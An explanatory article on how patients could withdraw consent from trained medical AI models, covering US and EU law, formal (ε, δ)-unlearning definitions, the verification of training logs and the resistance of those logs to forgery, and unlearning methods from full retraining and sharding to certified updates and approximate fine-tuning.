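In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used its power over unfair and deceptive business practices to make companies delete models. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data, covered algorithms derived from that data. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

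The Everalbum case of 2021 is the closest to a failed withdrawal of consent. Everalbum, a photo storage app company, told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It had also used some users' photos to develop facial recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the retained photos and the models it had developed with users' facial data, and to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. A sworn statement gives a company a strong reason to tell the truth, but it does not let outsiders check that the models have been deleted.

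These orders don't give Americans a general right to make a model forget them. Under federal health privacy rules, a patient can revoke, in writing, her permission for research, but the revocation doesn't apply to anything the hospital has already done in reliance on that permission. However, a company that promises to make a model forget data and fails to do so could face action for deception, even if no law required the promise.

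### Changes to the European rules

Under the European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU law, national access bodies will make health records available for research and other purposes, including training AI systems, mostly from March 2029. Article 71 lets people opt out at any time without giving a reason, and the EDPB cites it as an example of an unconditional right to object. It is easier to use than the GDPR's right, but it also isn't retroactive, so projects that an access body approved before the opt-out can continue to use the person's data. Researchers will work in secure environments and may take out only non-personal data, so they will be able to take out a trained model only if it is anonymous.

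The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, could change the GDPR. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which might have put more models outside the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council, which represents member states, agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. Negotiations on the final text can't start until the European Parliament settles its position.

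Two other proposals concern AI directly. One would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, and the other would allow some sensitive data, including health data, that end up in training sets, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. If a provider relies on legitimate interests, there is no consent to withdraw, so people have to object instead. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the Council's version "digital expropriation" and argues that its reference to the right to object adds nothing, because that right would apply anyway. That seems correct, but it also means that people would keep the right to object. The EDPB and its sister body for EU institutions considered the provision on legitimate interests unnecessary and wanted more clarity on the right to object if the provision stayed, according to a summary in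 *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

### What no court has decided

The law on stored records is fairly settled. Withdrawing consent stops future processing that relies on it, and the organisation must delete the records on request unless it has another legal basis or an exception applies. European regulators agree, through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), that training does not automatically make personal data anonymous. But the EDPB's opinions do not bind courts, and no court appears to have decided whether a model's weights are personal data under the GDPR, or whether withdrawing consent can require a provider to change a model it trained lawfully.

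Courts have reached different results in copyright cases on whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which they reproduced in response to simple prompts. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. Neither case concerned personal data, but both depended on what the particular model had kept. The EDPB would also look at what a model had kept to decide whether it holds any of a patient's data to erase.

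## What would count as having forgotten?

A court that ordered a hospital to make its model forget a patient would need a way to tell whether the hospital had complied. It could not reasonably require the unlearned model to have the same weights as the reference model, because training is partly random. A hospital that honestly retrained its model twice without the patient's data would get different weights each time.

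### Comparing what two procedures produce

The usual solution is to compare procedures instead of single models. Suppose the hospital trained on the retain set thousands of times. Some kinds of model would come up often and others rarely, which gives a probability distribution over models. Now suppose it trained on everyone's records and then ran its unlearning procedure, again thousands of times. The procedure forgets to the extent that the second distribution matches the first.

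To state this exactly, let:

- R be a reference model, trained from scratch on the retain set;
- U be an unlearned model, trained on all the records and then put through the unlearning procedure;
- S be any set of possible models, such as all those that give one patient's scan a probability of pneumonia above 90%;
- Pr[U in S] be the probability that U turns out to be one of the models in S, and Pr[R in S] the same probability for R.

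Under exact unlearning, Pr[U in S] = Pr[R in S] for every S, so every property of the model is exactly as likely as it would be if the hospital had never used the forget set.

The weaker standard, (ε, δ)-unlearning, lets the probabilities differ by a limited amount. For every S, both of these must hold:

Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ

Pr[R in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in S] + δ

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and ε and δ are numbers the provider states in advance. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) gives the definition in this form and treats exact unlearning as the case where both numbers are zero. If ε is 0.1, δ is zero and 10% of reference models fall in the pneumonia set, then between 9.0% and 11.1% of unlearned models must fall in it. Certified unlearning means someone has proved the two inequalities.

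The parameter δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that retrains perfectly 99 times in 100 and otherwise does nothing satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, even though one run in a hundred removes none of the patient's data. A provider that quotes a small ε should therefore also quote its δ, which should be tiny.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) requires the inequalities to hold for every possible forget set. This protects the few patients whose data leaves a strong trace, because a provider can't meet the standard by doing well on average.

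Researchers disagree about some details. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) requires only the first inequality. The aim is to rule out results that strongly suggest the provider did not retrain, while results that strongly suggest it did are acceptable.

Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, object that the definition rejects a provider that answers every request by replacing its model with a fixed, untrained one. That model is useless but has certainly forgotten everyone, and it fails because it doesn't resemble a retrained model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' version avoids this problem by letting the reference model come from a different training method, provided that method uses only the retain set. This seems right, since the person who withdrew consent has no interest in whether the model is any good.

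### What a verifier could detect

Suppose a verifier has a test that examines a model and flags it if it seems to carry the influence of the forget set. The test might send the model queries or read every weight. Let S be the set of models that the test flags. Then Pr[R in S] is the false positive rate, which is how often the test flags a model that never used the forget set. Pr[U in S] is the true positive rate, which is how often it flags a model that did use the forget set before unlearning. Putting these into the first inequality gives:

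true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

This holds for any test, including future ones. The table applies it to a test with a 1% false positive rate, taking δ as zero. The last column is for a verifier who at first thinks the model is equally likely to be an unlearned model or a reference model, and then sees the test flag it.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate | Belief that it is an unlearned model rises from 50% to at most |
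|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.09 | 20.1% | 95.3% |

With ε = 0.1, the best possible test is hardly better than guessing. With ε = 3, a test could catch one unlearned model in five while wrongly flagging one reference model in a hundred, which is hard to call forgetting. Once ε passes about 4.6, e^ε exceeds 100, so this inequality sets no limit at a 1% false positive rate.

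A verifier can use the inequality to refute a provider's claim. If the provider promises ε = 1 and a test with a 1% false positive rate reliably flags 10% of its unlearned models, the promise is false, because ε = 1 allows at most 2.7%. If the test flags only 2%, the promise could still be false, because a better test might flag more. Experiments can therefore establish a lower bound on ε, but not an upper bound.

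The guarantee has two limits that a patient might not expect. The rates describe many runs of the procedure, but she is concerned with the one model the hospital deployed. The guarantee also protects her only against someone who sees the new model alone. A clinic that kept the old version could compare the two models' confidence on her scan, and the difference might reveal that the hospital had removed her data. Even exact unlearning doesn't prevent such comparisons, and Chourasia and Shah leave them out of their analysis because they rely on something the provider published before the deletion request.

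### The same weights with and without a record

A verifier cannot determine whether a record's influence remains just by inspecting the finished model. Suppose the model is a single number, the average age of three patients aged 40, 50 and 60, which is 50. If the 50-year-old withdraws and the hospital retrains, the model is still 50. If the 60-year-old withdraws instead, it becomes 45. Leaving the model unchanged is therefore correct if the 50-year-old withdrew and wrong if the 60-year-old did, and a verifier who sees only the number 50 cannot tell which of them withdrew.

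Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) made this argument for neural networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step adjusts the model by the average of the changes computed from a small batch of records, and different batches can give nearly the same average.

Suppose the hospital keeps a training log that lists the weights before every step and the batch it used. A verifier can check the log by repeating some steps, allowing for small differences between computers. To hide that it used a patient's record, the hospital leaves all the weights unchanged. Wherever her record appears in the log, it replaces the batch with one that leaves her out and would have produced almost the same step. The forged log then describes a training run that never used her data and ended with exactly the weights the hospital already had.

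Large batches make this easier. If the adjustments from single records have a total variance of σ², the chance that the average over b records lies at least t from the overall average is at most σ²/(b × t²). Doubling the batch size halves this bound, so large batches of similar patients tend to produce similar steps. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew many alternative batches from the remaining images and kept the one whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the resulting weights and the original weights was about 0.000001.

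The argument is most damaging to definitions based only on the resulting model. Xue and colleagues describe two groups of approximate methods, one meant to produce weights close to a reference model's and the other to produce similar behaviour on the forget set. If a model trained with a patient's record can have the same weights as one trained without it, neither kind of closeness shows that the provider did anything. The (ε, δ) definition avoids this problem because it describes a procedure, including how that procedure picks its batches. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees, but point out that somebody still has to check that the provider ran the certified method.

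### How hard is it to forge a training log?

Later work suggests that forging is harder than the first experiments implied. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) set out conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given training step. A verifier can quickly check these conditions on a real training run, and every step sampled in the paper's experiments met them. But this result assumes that the verifier accepts no error when repeating a step.

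In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that a verifier can achieve zero error on the same hardware and software by switching off a common speed optimisation. They think requiring zero error may be necessary for medical models but is unrealistic when the original hardware is no longer available.

They then compared the error from forging with the differences between honest repetitions. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was usually at least 10,000 times the largest honest one, so a verifier would easily notice. A single withdrawal is closer to their other case, in which the forger replaces one record and keeps the rest of the batch. In that case, the error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest level, except with one low-precision number format, where it sometimes matched the honest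 level.

Forgery was easier when the model already handled the record well, because a record the model gets right barely changes the weights and can be replaced by another such record. But early in training most records still change the weights a good deal, and a forger has to replace the patient's record every time it appears, usually once in each pass through the data. A complete forgery is therefore difficult, though perhaps less so for an ordinary patient than for an unusual one.

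The verifier also has to decide how much error to accept. In one of Suliman and colleagues' examples, a verifier repeats steps on its own graphics processor, finds that the results match to within 0.00000001, and adopts that as the limit. An honest provider that trained on a different processor could show errors a hundred times larger and fail. Raising the limit so that honest providers pass also makes forgery easier.

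Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the volume of possible records that could replace a given one shrinks at least as fast as the permitted error raised to the power (d − r)/2. Here d is the number of values in a record, and r is, roughly, the number of ways of changing the record that hardly affect the training step. If d − r is 100, halving the permitted error cuts the upper limit on that volume by a factor of 2^50, or about a thousand trillion. A forger would almost never find a suitable record by chance and would have to construct a strange one, which statistical tests on the training data might detect.

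These replies make forging a smaller practical threat, but they all assume the verifier can see the training log and its records. Few hospitals could give a patient that access, since the records include everyone else's data. None of the replies lets a verifier tell from the weights alone whether a record was used, so Thudi and colleagues' main point still holds. More recent work, such as *zkUnlearner* (2025), offers forging-resistant cryptographic proofs that the provider followed the procedure.

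### Influence and information

Everything so far concerns the influence of a person's records on a model, but some people who withdraw consent care more about whether the model can still reveal facts about them.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing data's influence from suppressing a model's outputs, and argues that doing one does not achieve the other. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of him. Similarly, a model retrained without a woman's records can still infer her state of health if a user supplies public details about her, because it has learned about similar people.

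*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) deliberately accepts this kind of leftover. In one example, Alice posts on a public bulletin board and Bob copies her posts. When Alice deletes her data, the board removes her posts but not Bob's copies. The paper's definition requires that the board's remaining contents could have arisen from only what everyone else sent it. The paper contrasts this with a stricter standard, under which nobody could tell that Alice had ever used the board. No public board could meet that standard, because it would have to keep her posts secret from the start.

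Each approach can lead to the wrong answer for a patient. Suppose the woman whose brother's notes mention her diagnosis withdraws consent to keep it private. The hospital retrains its text model without her records, which is exact unlearning with ε = 0. The model has now forgotten her by the influence-based definition, but it still reveals her diagnosis when a doctor asks about her family.

Suppose she withdraws because the hospital has started selling the model and she doesn't want to contribute to it. The hospital leaves the weights unchanged and adds a filter that blocks every answer about her. By an information-based definition, the model has forgotten her, since nobody can learn anything about her from it. Yet the hospital is still selling a product that her records helped to make. The same definition would reject a model retrained without her records if it had no filter, because her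 brother's notes contain information about her.

Influence seems the better standard when consent is withdrawn. Her consent covers the use of her own records, and her brother is entitled to leave his in. Bogen and colleagues suggest that when the complaint is lack of consent, suppressing outputs may be irrelevant, and that inferences drawn from other people's properly obtained data may be acceptable. But a hospital that removes only the influence of her records should tell her that the model may still reveal the diagnosis. The hospital may also face a separate legal question, because European regulators' test for whether a model is anonymous depends on what someone could extract from it.

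The influence-based definition also assumes that someone has already chosen the forget set. Bogen and colleagues use the example of a person who wants their pictures removed from an image generator's training data. The provider must decide whether to also remove family photographs, or pictures in which the person stands in the background. A hospital faces the same choice over the sentence in the brother's notes. If it leaves that sentence out of the forget set, it can meet the definition and still disappoint her.

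Marino and colleagues answer that defining "unlearning" too broadly causes unnecessary confusion. They would reserve the word for methods that change the model's weights, and evaluate output filters separately. A hospital could then no longer describe a filter as unlearning. But a provider could still claim unlearning after changing the weights just enough to stop the model from mentioning someone, even if most of her records' influence remains.

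### When people withdraw because of the model

Many proofs of unlearning assume that what a model has revealed doesn't affect who withdraws. Gupta and colleagues point out that this is often unrealistic. If researchers publish an attack that identifies certain patients in the training data, those patients are more likely to withdraw.

This can break a method that is otherwise exact. Suppose the hospital divides its patients at random among ten small models and combines their answers, so that after a withdrawal it has to retrain only one of them. If the published answers reveal who is in the first group, and all of those patients withdraw, the hospital has one empty group and nine full ones. Training from scratch would have spread the remaining patients over all ten, so the empty group shows that the hospital didn't start again.

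Gupta and colleagues demonstrated failures of this kind on standard image datasets. They propose adding noise to what the provider publishes, so that it reveals little about the random choices made in training. In their experiments, less noise than their proof required was enough to defeat their own attacks. Methods that make no random choices, or make them only after the request arrives, don't have this problem.

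Chourasia and Shah show that even complete retraining can reveal a deleted record. In their example, the model is the sum of its records, and the database is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record withdraws. Otherwise, everyone with a positive record does. The first database adds up to −1, so −2 and −1 are deleted and the retrained model is 2. The second adds up to 1, so 1 and 2 are deleted and the retrained model is −2. The middle record is deleted in both cases, but anyone who knows how people react to the sum can work out what it was from the new model.

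An outsider would rarely know people's reactions so precisely. Still, if a model exposed patients with a particular condition and most of them withdrew their data, the absence of their records from the next model could indicate that a former patient had that condition. Chourasia and Shah conclude that a provider can protect deleted records only if it also limits what its models reveal about the remaining records.

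### One patient or sixty

Differential privacy limits each record's influence during training. If no single record can change the distribution of models by more than ε and δ allow, the model already satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning for any one record. Under Cohen and colleagues' definition, a provider that trains this way and then destroys the dataset can ignore later deletion requests, though patients might be surprised that this counts as honouring their withdrawal.

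The guarantee weakens when several people leave. Each record removed can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing k records can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). If ε is 0.1 for each record and 60 patients with one record each withdraw, the group's ε is 6, which is far too large to limit a test with a 1% false positive rate. To keep the group's ε at 1, the hospital would need an ε of about 0.017 for each record. The δ also grows, and for two records it can reach (1 + e^ε) × δ.

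Sarmasarkar and colleagues stress that certified unlearning is a guarantee about the whole forget set, so a certificate with ε = 1 for all 60 patients together is much stronger than one with ε = 1 for each of them. If the hospital handles the withdrawals one at a time, and each update starts from the previous unlearned model and adds an error of up to ε, the total after 60 updates can reach 60ε unless the provider proves a better limit for the whole series.

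A single patient can also be a group in this sense. If she contributed twelve scans and the hospital quotes ε = 0.1 per scan, the ε for all her data is 1.2. A test with a 1% false positive rate could then have a true positive rate as high as 3.3%, compared with 1.1% for a single scan.

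## How can one person's data be removed from a model?

The surest way to remove a patient's data from a model is to discard the model and train a new one without that data. The other methods aim for the same or a similar result with less computation.

### Training again without her

Full retraining starts from new random weights and repeats the original training on the retain set. The result is a reference model by definition, so this is exact unlearning and the hospital does not need to prove a value of ε. The method fails only if the hospital loses track of her data, for example by leaving a copy of her scan in another version of the training files.

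Retraining takes a lot of time and computing power. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) found in *Machine Unlearning* that training time grows in proportion to the number of records, so leaving out 60 patients in 100,000 saves almost no time. Porter and colleagues estimate that retraining a large model often takes days to weeks on specialised hardware. A survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), calls retraining infeasible for language models with tens of billions of weights.

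Retraining would be easier for the hospital than this suggests. Its scan model is much smaller and would probably take hours or days to retrain. Its text model learned from patients' notes only during fine-tuning, so if the hospital kept the general-purpose weights, it can start from those and repeat only the fine-tuning.

Computing is only part of the work of removing data. Porter and colleagues want hospitals to treat an unlearned model like any other clinical update, by deciding beforehand how much performance it may lose and checking its performance for vulnerable groups separately. The hospital would have to repeat those checks for every new version, even if producing the weights took little computing.

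Some simple models allow exact removal of a person's data without retraining them from scratch. Cao and Yang's original method, as Xue and colleagues describe it, rewrites the training procedure so that it depends on a few totals instead of individual records. In the earlier example of three patients' average age, the hospital keeps the total, 150, and the count, 3. When the 60-year-old withdraws, it subtracts 60 from the total and 1 from the count, and the new average is 90/2 = 45. A neural network has no such totals, because each training step depends on the weights that earlier steps produced.

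### Splitting the patients into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues' own method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), limits how much of the model a record can affect. The hospital has to adopt it before training:

1. It divides the patients at random into shards, for example 20 shards of 5,000, with all of a patient's records in the same shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and passes nothing between them.
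3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices. It trains on the first slice and saves the weights as a checkpoint, then trains on the first two slices and saves again, and so on.
4. To read a new scan, it runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote, or averages their probabilities.

When a patient withdraws, the hospital finds the slice containing her records, deletes them, and retrains from the last checkpoint saved before that slice. It must also delete the later checkpoints, because her data influenced them. The result is exact unlearning, unless people withdraw because of what the models revealed, which is the case Gupta and colleagues exploited.

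One withdrawal means retraining on at most 5,000 patients instead of 100,000. Dividing each shard into R slices also reduces the average computation needed to retrain it to 2/3 + 1/(3R) of what it would otherwise be, so even a very large number of slices saves no more than a third.

A batch of 60 withdrawals, however, affects almost every shard. Each withdrawal has a 0.95 probability of missing a given shard, so all 60 miss it with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The hospital should therefore expect to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.95^60) ≈ 19.1 of its 20 shards, which is hardly better than starting again. Ignoring slices, the table shows how many patients' data the hospital has to train on again, depending on how long it waits, if the 60 withdrawals are spread evenly over the year.

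| When the hospital retrains | Shards retrained each time | Patients retrained on in a year, with shards | Same, with full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every withdrawal | 1 | 300,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Monthly, 5 withdrawals | 4.5 | 271,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Quarterly, 15 withdrawals | 10.7 | 215,000 | 400,000 |
| Yearly, 60 withdrawals | 19.1 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

SISA is thus most useful to a provider that wants to act on each request quickly. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage disappears once a batch contains more than three times as many requests as there are shards, which is 60 requests for 20 shards. A hospital that has to retest its scan model before every release is unlikely to release 60 versions a year. With quarterly releases, sharding would still save nearly half of the computing, but retesting may cost more than the computing.

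The measured speedups were smaller than the twentyfold ideal. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing 8 records from a dataset of shopping histories was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and removing 18 pictures from a set of house-number photographs was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, removing 39 pictures was only 1.36 times as fast, and the correct label was among the model's five best guesses 19 percentage points less often.

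Accuracy fell on ImageNet because each shard had too few examples of each category, and medical data could easily have the same problem. If 40 of the hospital's patients have a certain rare disease, a shard contains two of them on average. The 20 models may all fail to learn to recognise it, in which case voting won't help. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by starting every shard from a model already trained on public pictures. With ten shards, this reduced the loss to about four points on a different dataset, which had 100 categories.

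They also suggest putting people who are likely to withdraw into separate small shards, so that the other shards rarely need retraining. They warn that this could make predictions less fair, which seems a serious objection in a hospital. If one group of patients distrusts research more than others, a single small model would be trained on their data, and 19 models trained on data from few people like them would outvote it.

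Researchers are still developing the method. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove a whole category from image networks. Xue and colleagues describe versions that freeze most of a large model and retrain only small added modules, called adapters. This approach might suit the hospital's text model, since its general-purpose part was not trained on the patients' notes.

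### Correcting the weights directly

Certified methods start from the trained model and change its weights by a calculated amount, then rely on random noise to hide whatever error remains. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, did this for models whose training error is convex, meaning that it has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, is a common medical example. Their update is:

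w_new = w + H⁻¹Δ

- w is the list of current weights.
- Δ is the gradient of the withdrawn patient's part of the error, including her share of a penalty on large weights. It describes how her part of the error changes as each weight changes.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the bowl for the retain set curves in each direction.

At the bottom of the original bowl, the gradients of all the records cancel. Removing her record leaves an imbalance the size of Δ. Dividing Δ by the curvature, H, gives the distance to the new lowest point, and moving that distance is called a Newton step. In the average-age example, let each patient's error be half the squared distance between their age and the model's answer. For the 60-year-old, Δ is 50 − 60 = −10. Each of the two remaining patients adds 1 to the curvature, so H is 2. The new answer is 50 − 10/2 = 45,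 the same as retraining would give.

The step is exact whenever the error is a squared distance like this. In logistic regression it stops slightly short of the lowest point, and the small remaining gap could reveal that the patient's data was used. Guo and colleagues imagine a model in which each record controls its own weight. The patient's weight would be zero in a reference model, so a tiny nonzero weight reveals that she was in the training data.

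To hide the difference, the hospital adds random noise that tilts the bowl during the original training. Nobody can then tell whether a small deviation comes from the tilt or from an imperfect removal. If σ is the size of the noise, the errors left by all removals may add up to at most σε/c, where c is √(2 log(1.5/δ)). When the next removal would exceed this limit, the hospital has to retrain with fresh noise.

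Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of scenes, with ε = 1. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. Allowing more than 10,000 removals before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. In a separate test on handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped ones required the largest corrections, so an unusual patient would probably use up more of the budget than an ordinary one.

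The method doesn't scale to large networks, because H has a row and a column for every weight. For a network of 1.5 million weights, about the size of the smallest in Knolle and colleagues' tests on skin photographs, H would hold more than two trillion numbers. A practical compromise is to turn each scan into a list of features using a public network that wasn't trained on the hospital's patients, and to train only a final logistic regression on patient data. The certificate then covers everything the patients' data influenced. If the hospital also trains the feature network on its patients' data, that network needs its own guarantee.

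### Certificates for whole neural networks

The error surface of a neural network has many low points, and training without one record can lead to a different low point. A single Newton step can't move the model there, so newer methods repeat some training and add noise.

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, return to a checkpoint from partway through training, run the remaining K steps on the retain set and add random noise to the final weights. Unlike a SISA checkpoint, this one already carries the withdrawn patients' influence, which is why the noise is necessary. Its standard deviation has to be:

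σ = 2mG × h(K) × √(2 log(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

Here the provider removes m of the n records, G is the largest gradient any record can have, and L is the limit on how quickly gradients change with the weights. The factor h(K) shrinks as the provider repeats more steps and reaches zero at full retraining, when the provider repeats all of them.

How fast h(K) shrinks depends heavily on the settings. If training took 1,000 steps and the step size multiplied by L is 0.01, repeating the last 500 steps reduces the noise by only about 1%, and repeating the last 900 reduces it by 37%. With smaller steps or shorter training, repeating the same share of the steps reduces the noise more. The proof also assumes that every step uses the entire dataset, while providers normally train on small batches. It further assumes that the provider knows L and G, which are hard to work out for a modern network.

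Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid these assumptions. Their method works however the provider trained the original model. It first shrinks the weights, if necessary, so that their overall size is at most C₀. It then fine-tunes on the retain set with steps of the form:

new weights = old weights − γ × (clipped gradient + λ × old weights) + noise

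The step size is γ. Clipping limits the size of each gradient to C₁, and the term with λ pulls the weights towards zero. Each step slightly reduces the starting point's influence, and the noise hides what remains. After fewer than 100 such steps, the provider switches to ordinary fine-tuning to restore accuracy.

In one test, on a network of about 20,000 weights that classifies small photographs, the certified steps cut accuracy almost to zero before it recovered. With ε = 1 and a tenth of the data removed, the network got back to 40% accuracy in 10 passes through the data, while retraining took 18. Reaching 50% took 23 or 24 passes, compared with 30 for retraining. The saving was smaller for a larger network trained on public pictures, with a small final part trained on the private data. On a task with 100 categories, the method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy and retraining took 34.

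The noise does more damage in larger networks, because every weight receives some of it. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied the same kind of noisy fine-tuning to a small image transformer, a more modern type of network. Its accuracy dropped from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

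They also explain why better engineering alone may not solve this. The standard proof holds for any starting weights. Suppose 100 steps of the procedure turn the hospital's trained model into an accurate unlearned one. Under the guarantee, 100 steps from random weights must produce a nearly indistinguishable model, which should be accurate too. But training an accurate model from random weights on only the retain set is retraining, so the hospital could retrain in 100 steps and unlearning would be no quicker. The argument applies only to guarantees that ignore how the provider trained the model.

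Dolgova and Stich therefore measure how far apart models trained with and without the forget set usually end up, and add only enough noise to cover that distance, one block of weights at a time. In a test that removed one of ten picture categories, this took 0.85 minutes and gave 83.4% accuracy, compared with 46 minutes and 86.1% for retraining. This is an improvement, but the certificate now depends on an estimate from ten pairs of training runs. Those runs would need more computation than a single retraining, so the method saves computation only if a hospital can reuse the estimate for many similar withdrawals.

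*From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out another gap: certificates describe ideal mathematical objects, while a provider releases a file of rounded numbers. It proposes checking the file itself, and withholding or repairing the model if the check is inconclusive.

### Training the model to stop answering

Approximate methods are fast enough for large models because they don't have to prove that the data has been removed. Each one trains the existing model a little further on a new objective, and how the method fails depends largely on what that objective rewards.

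**Fine-tuning on the retain set** trains the model further on the remaining records, with no term in the objective for the withdrawn patient's data. Her influence is meant to fade as the weights change, because networks often lose old skills while learning new ones. But if the model already does well on the retain set, training may barely change the weights. In the baseline results that Dolgova and Stich report for removing a picture category, fine-tuning took 2.6 minutes, and the model still recognised more than half of the pictures it should have forgotten.

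**Gradient ascent on the forget set** reverses ordinary training by rewarding large errors on the withdrawn records. In the same results, it took nine seconds, and the model then got 94% of the removed category wrong. But when one patient's data is removed, the model should usually still classify her scan correctly, and gradient ascent trains it not to. The reward also has no limit. For a language model, cutting the probability of an answer from one in a thousand to one in a million increases the reward as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand, so training can keep damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the answer. Many versions add ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

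**Negative preference optimisation** treats the forgotten answer as one that a user disliked. Its loss, which training tries to make small, is:

(2/β) × log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability the original model gave the answer, p_new is the probability the changed model gives it, and β is a setting. If β is 1, cutting the probability to a thousandth of its old value reduces the loss from 1.39 to 0.002. Cutting it further barely reduces the loss, so the model is less likely to become unusable than under gradient ascent.

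**Representation editing** changes the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. One version, RMU, trains the model to push these numbers towards a neutral direction when the input resembles the forget set, and to keep them close to their old values otherwise. The model can meet this training goal by scrambling the numbers at the chosen layers, even if the weights elsewhere still hold what it learned.

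Each of these objectives scores the model on a set of examples, without comparing it with a reference model, so any change to the weights that improves the score satisfies the objective. Suppose the hospital's text model has memorised a woman's diagnosis. Further training could erase the link between her and the disease, or it could leave the link intact and make the model answer vaguely when a question looks like those in the forget set. The second change would score just as well and may be smaller, particularly if the objective also penalises changes to everything else. The diagnosis may then reappear when someone asks a different question or trains the model a little more.

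Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven approximate removal methods on language models with one to eight billion weights. They judged each method on whether it forgot the data, kept other knowledge, hid the removal, and left evidence that the provider could show to the person who requested it. No method met all four criteria. Ten of the eleven lost too much other knowledge in a test that used questions about invented authors and required a tenth of the data to be forgotten.

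Their remedy improves the scores without removing the data. The original model drafts each reply, and the system compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to it. If the unlearned model's probability is much lower, the system rejects the draft and tries again. This filters the output, but the original model is still in service, and its weights still carry the influence of every withdrawn record.

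Another approach learns the correction from examples. In *Learning to Unlearn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly train small models with and without some of their records, then train a neural network to predict the weights without those records from the weights with them. Once this network is trained, each removal is very quick. The method is mainly for models with few weights and very large datasets, and they tested it on up to 11 million rows. Their proof limits how much accuracy the model can lose, but it doesn't limit how much of a person's influence remains.

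### Keeping records outside the weights

The hospital could avoid most of this by keeping patients' notes in a retrieval store instead of training its text model on them. When a doctor asks about a patient, the software finds the relevant notes and adds them to the model's input, without changing the weights.

To remove a patient, the hospital deletes her notes and their entries in the search index, which usually include numerical summaries of each passage. This takes seconds and needs no added noise or proof. Guo and colleagues likewise note that deleting a stored case from a nearest-neighbour model removes it exactly, with ε = 0.

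The right to erasure also clearly covers a store, but it may not cover a model's weights. However, anyone who breaks into the store can read the notes directly.

Deleting her notes from the store leaves behind the logs and prompt histories that Porter and colleagues mention, as well as the letters and summaries the system wrote while the notes were there. If the hospital has filed one of these letters or summaries in her brother's record, the system can retrieve it there. Fine-tuning the model on past conversations would put her information back into the weights.

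Retrieval also can't replace all training. A store can supply a patient's drug history, but it doesn't teach a model to write in the hospital's style or to read a scan. For scans, the hospital could use features from a public neural network to find similar stored images, then check those patients' diagnoses. Porter and colleagues recommend retrieval only where clinical performance permits, and the hospital would have to test whether this method reads scans well enough.

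### What providers use in practice

Few providers seem to use any of these methods on deployed models. The clearest examples Porter and colleagues found were in image generators such as Stable Diffusion, from which companies have removed artists' styles or adult content, and in collaborative medical imaging research, where a hospital that leaves can have its contribution removed. There appears to be no documented case of a provider removing one person's training data from a large deployed language model because that person withdrew consent.

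Researchers have mostly run certified methods on small networks or on the last layers of larger ones. Approximate methods scale to models with billions of weights, but audits by Sarmasarkar and colleagues found large values of ε for several of them, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set.

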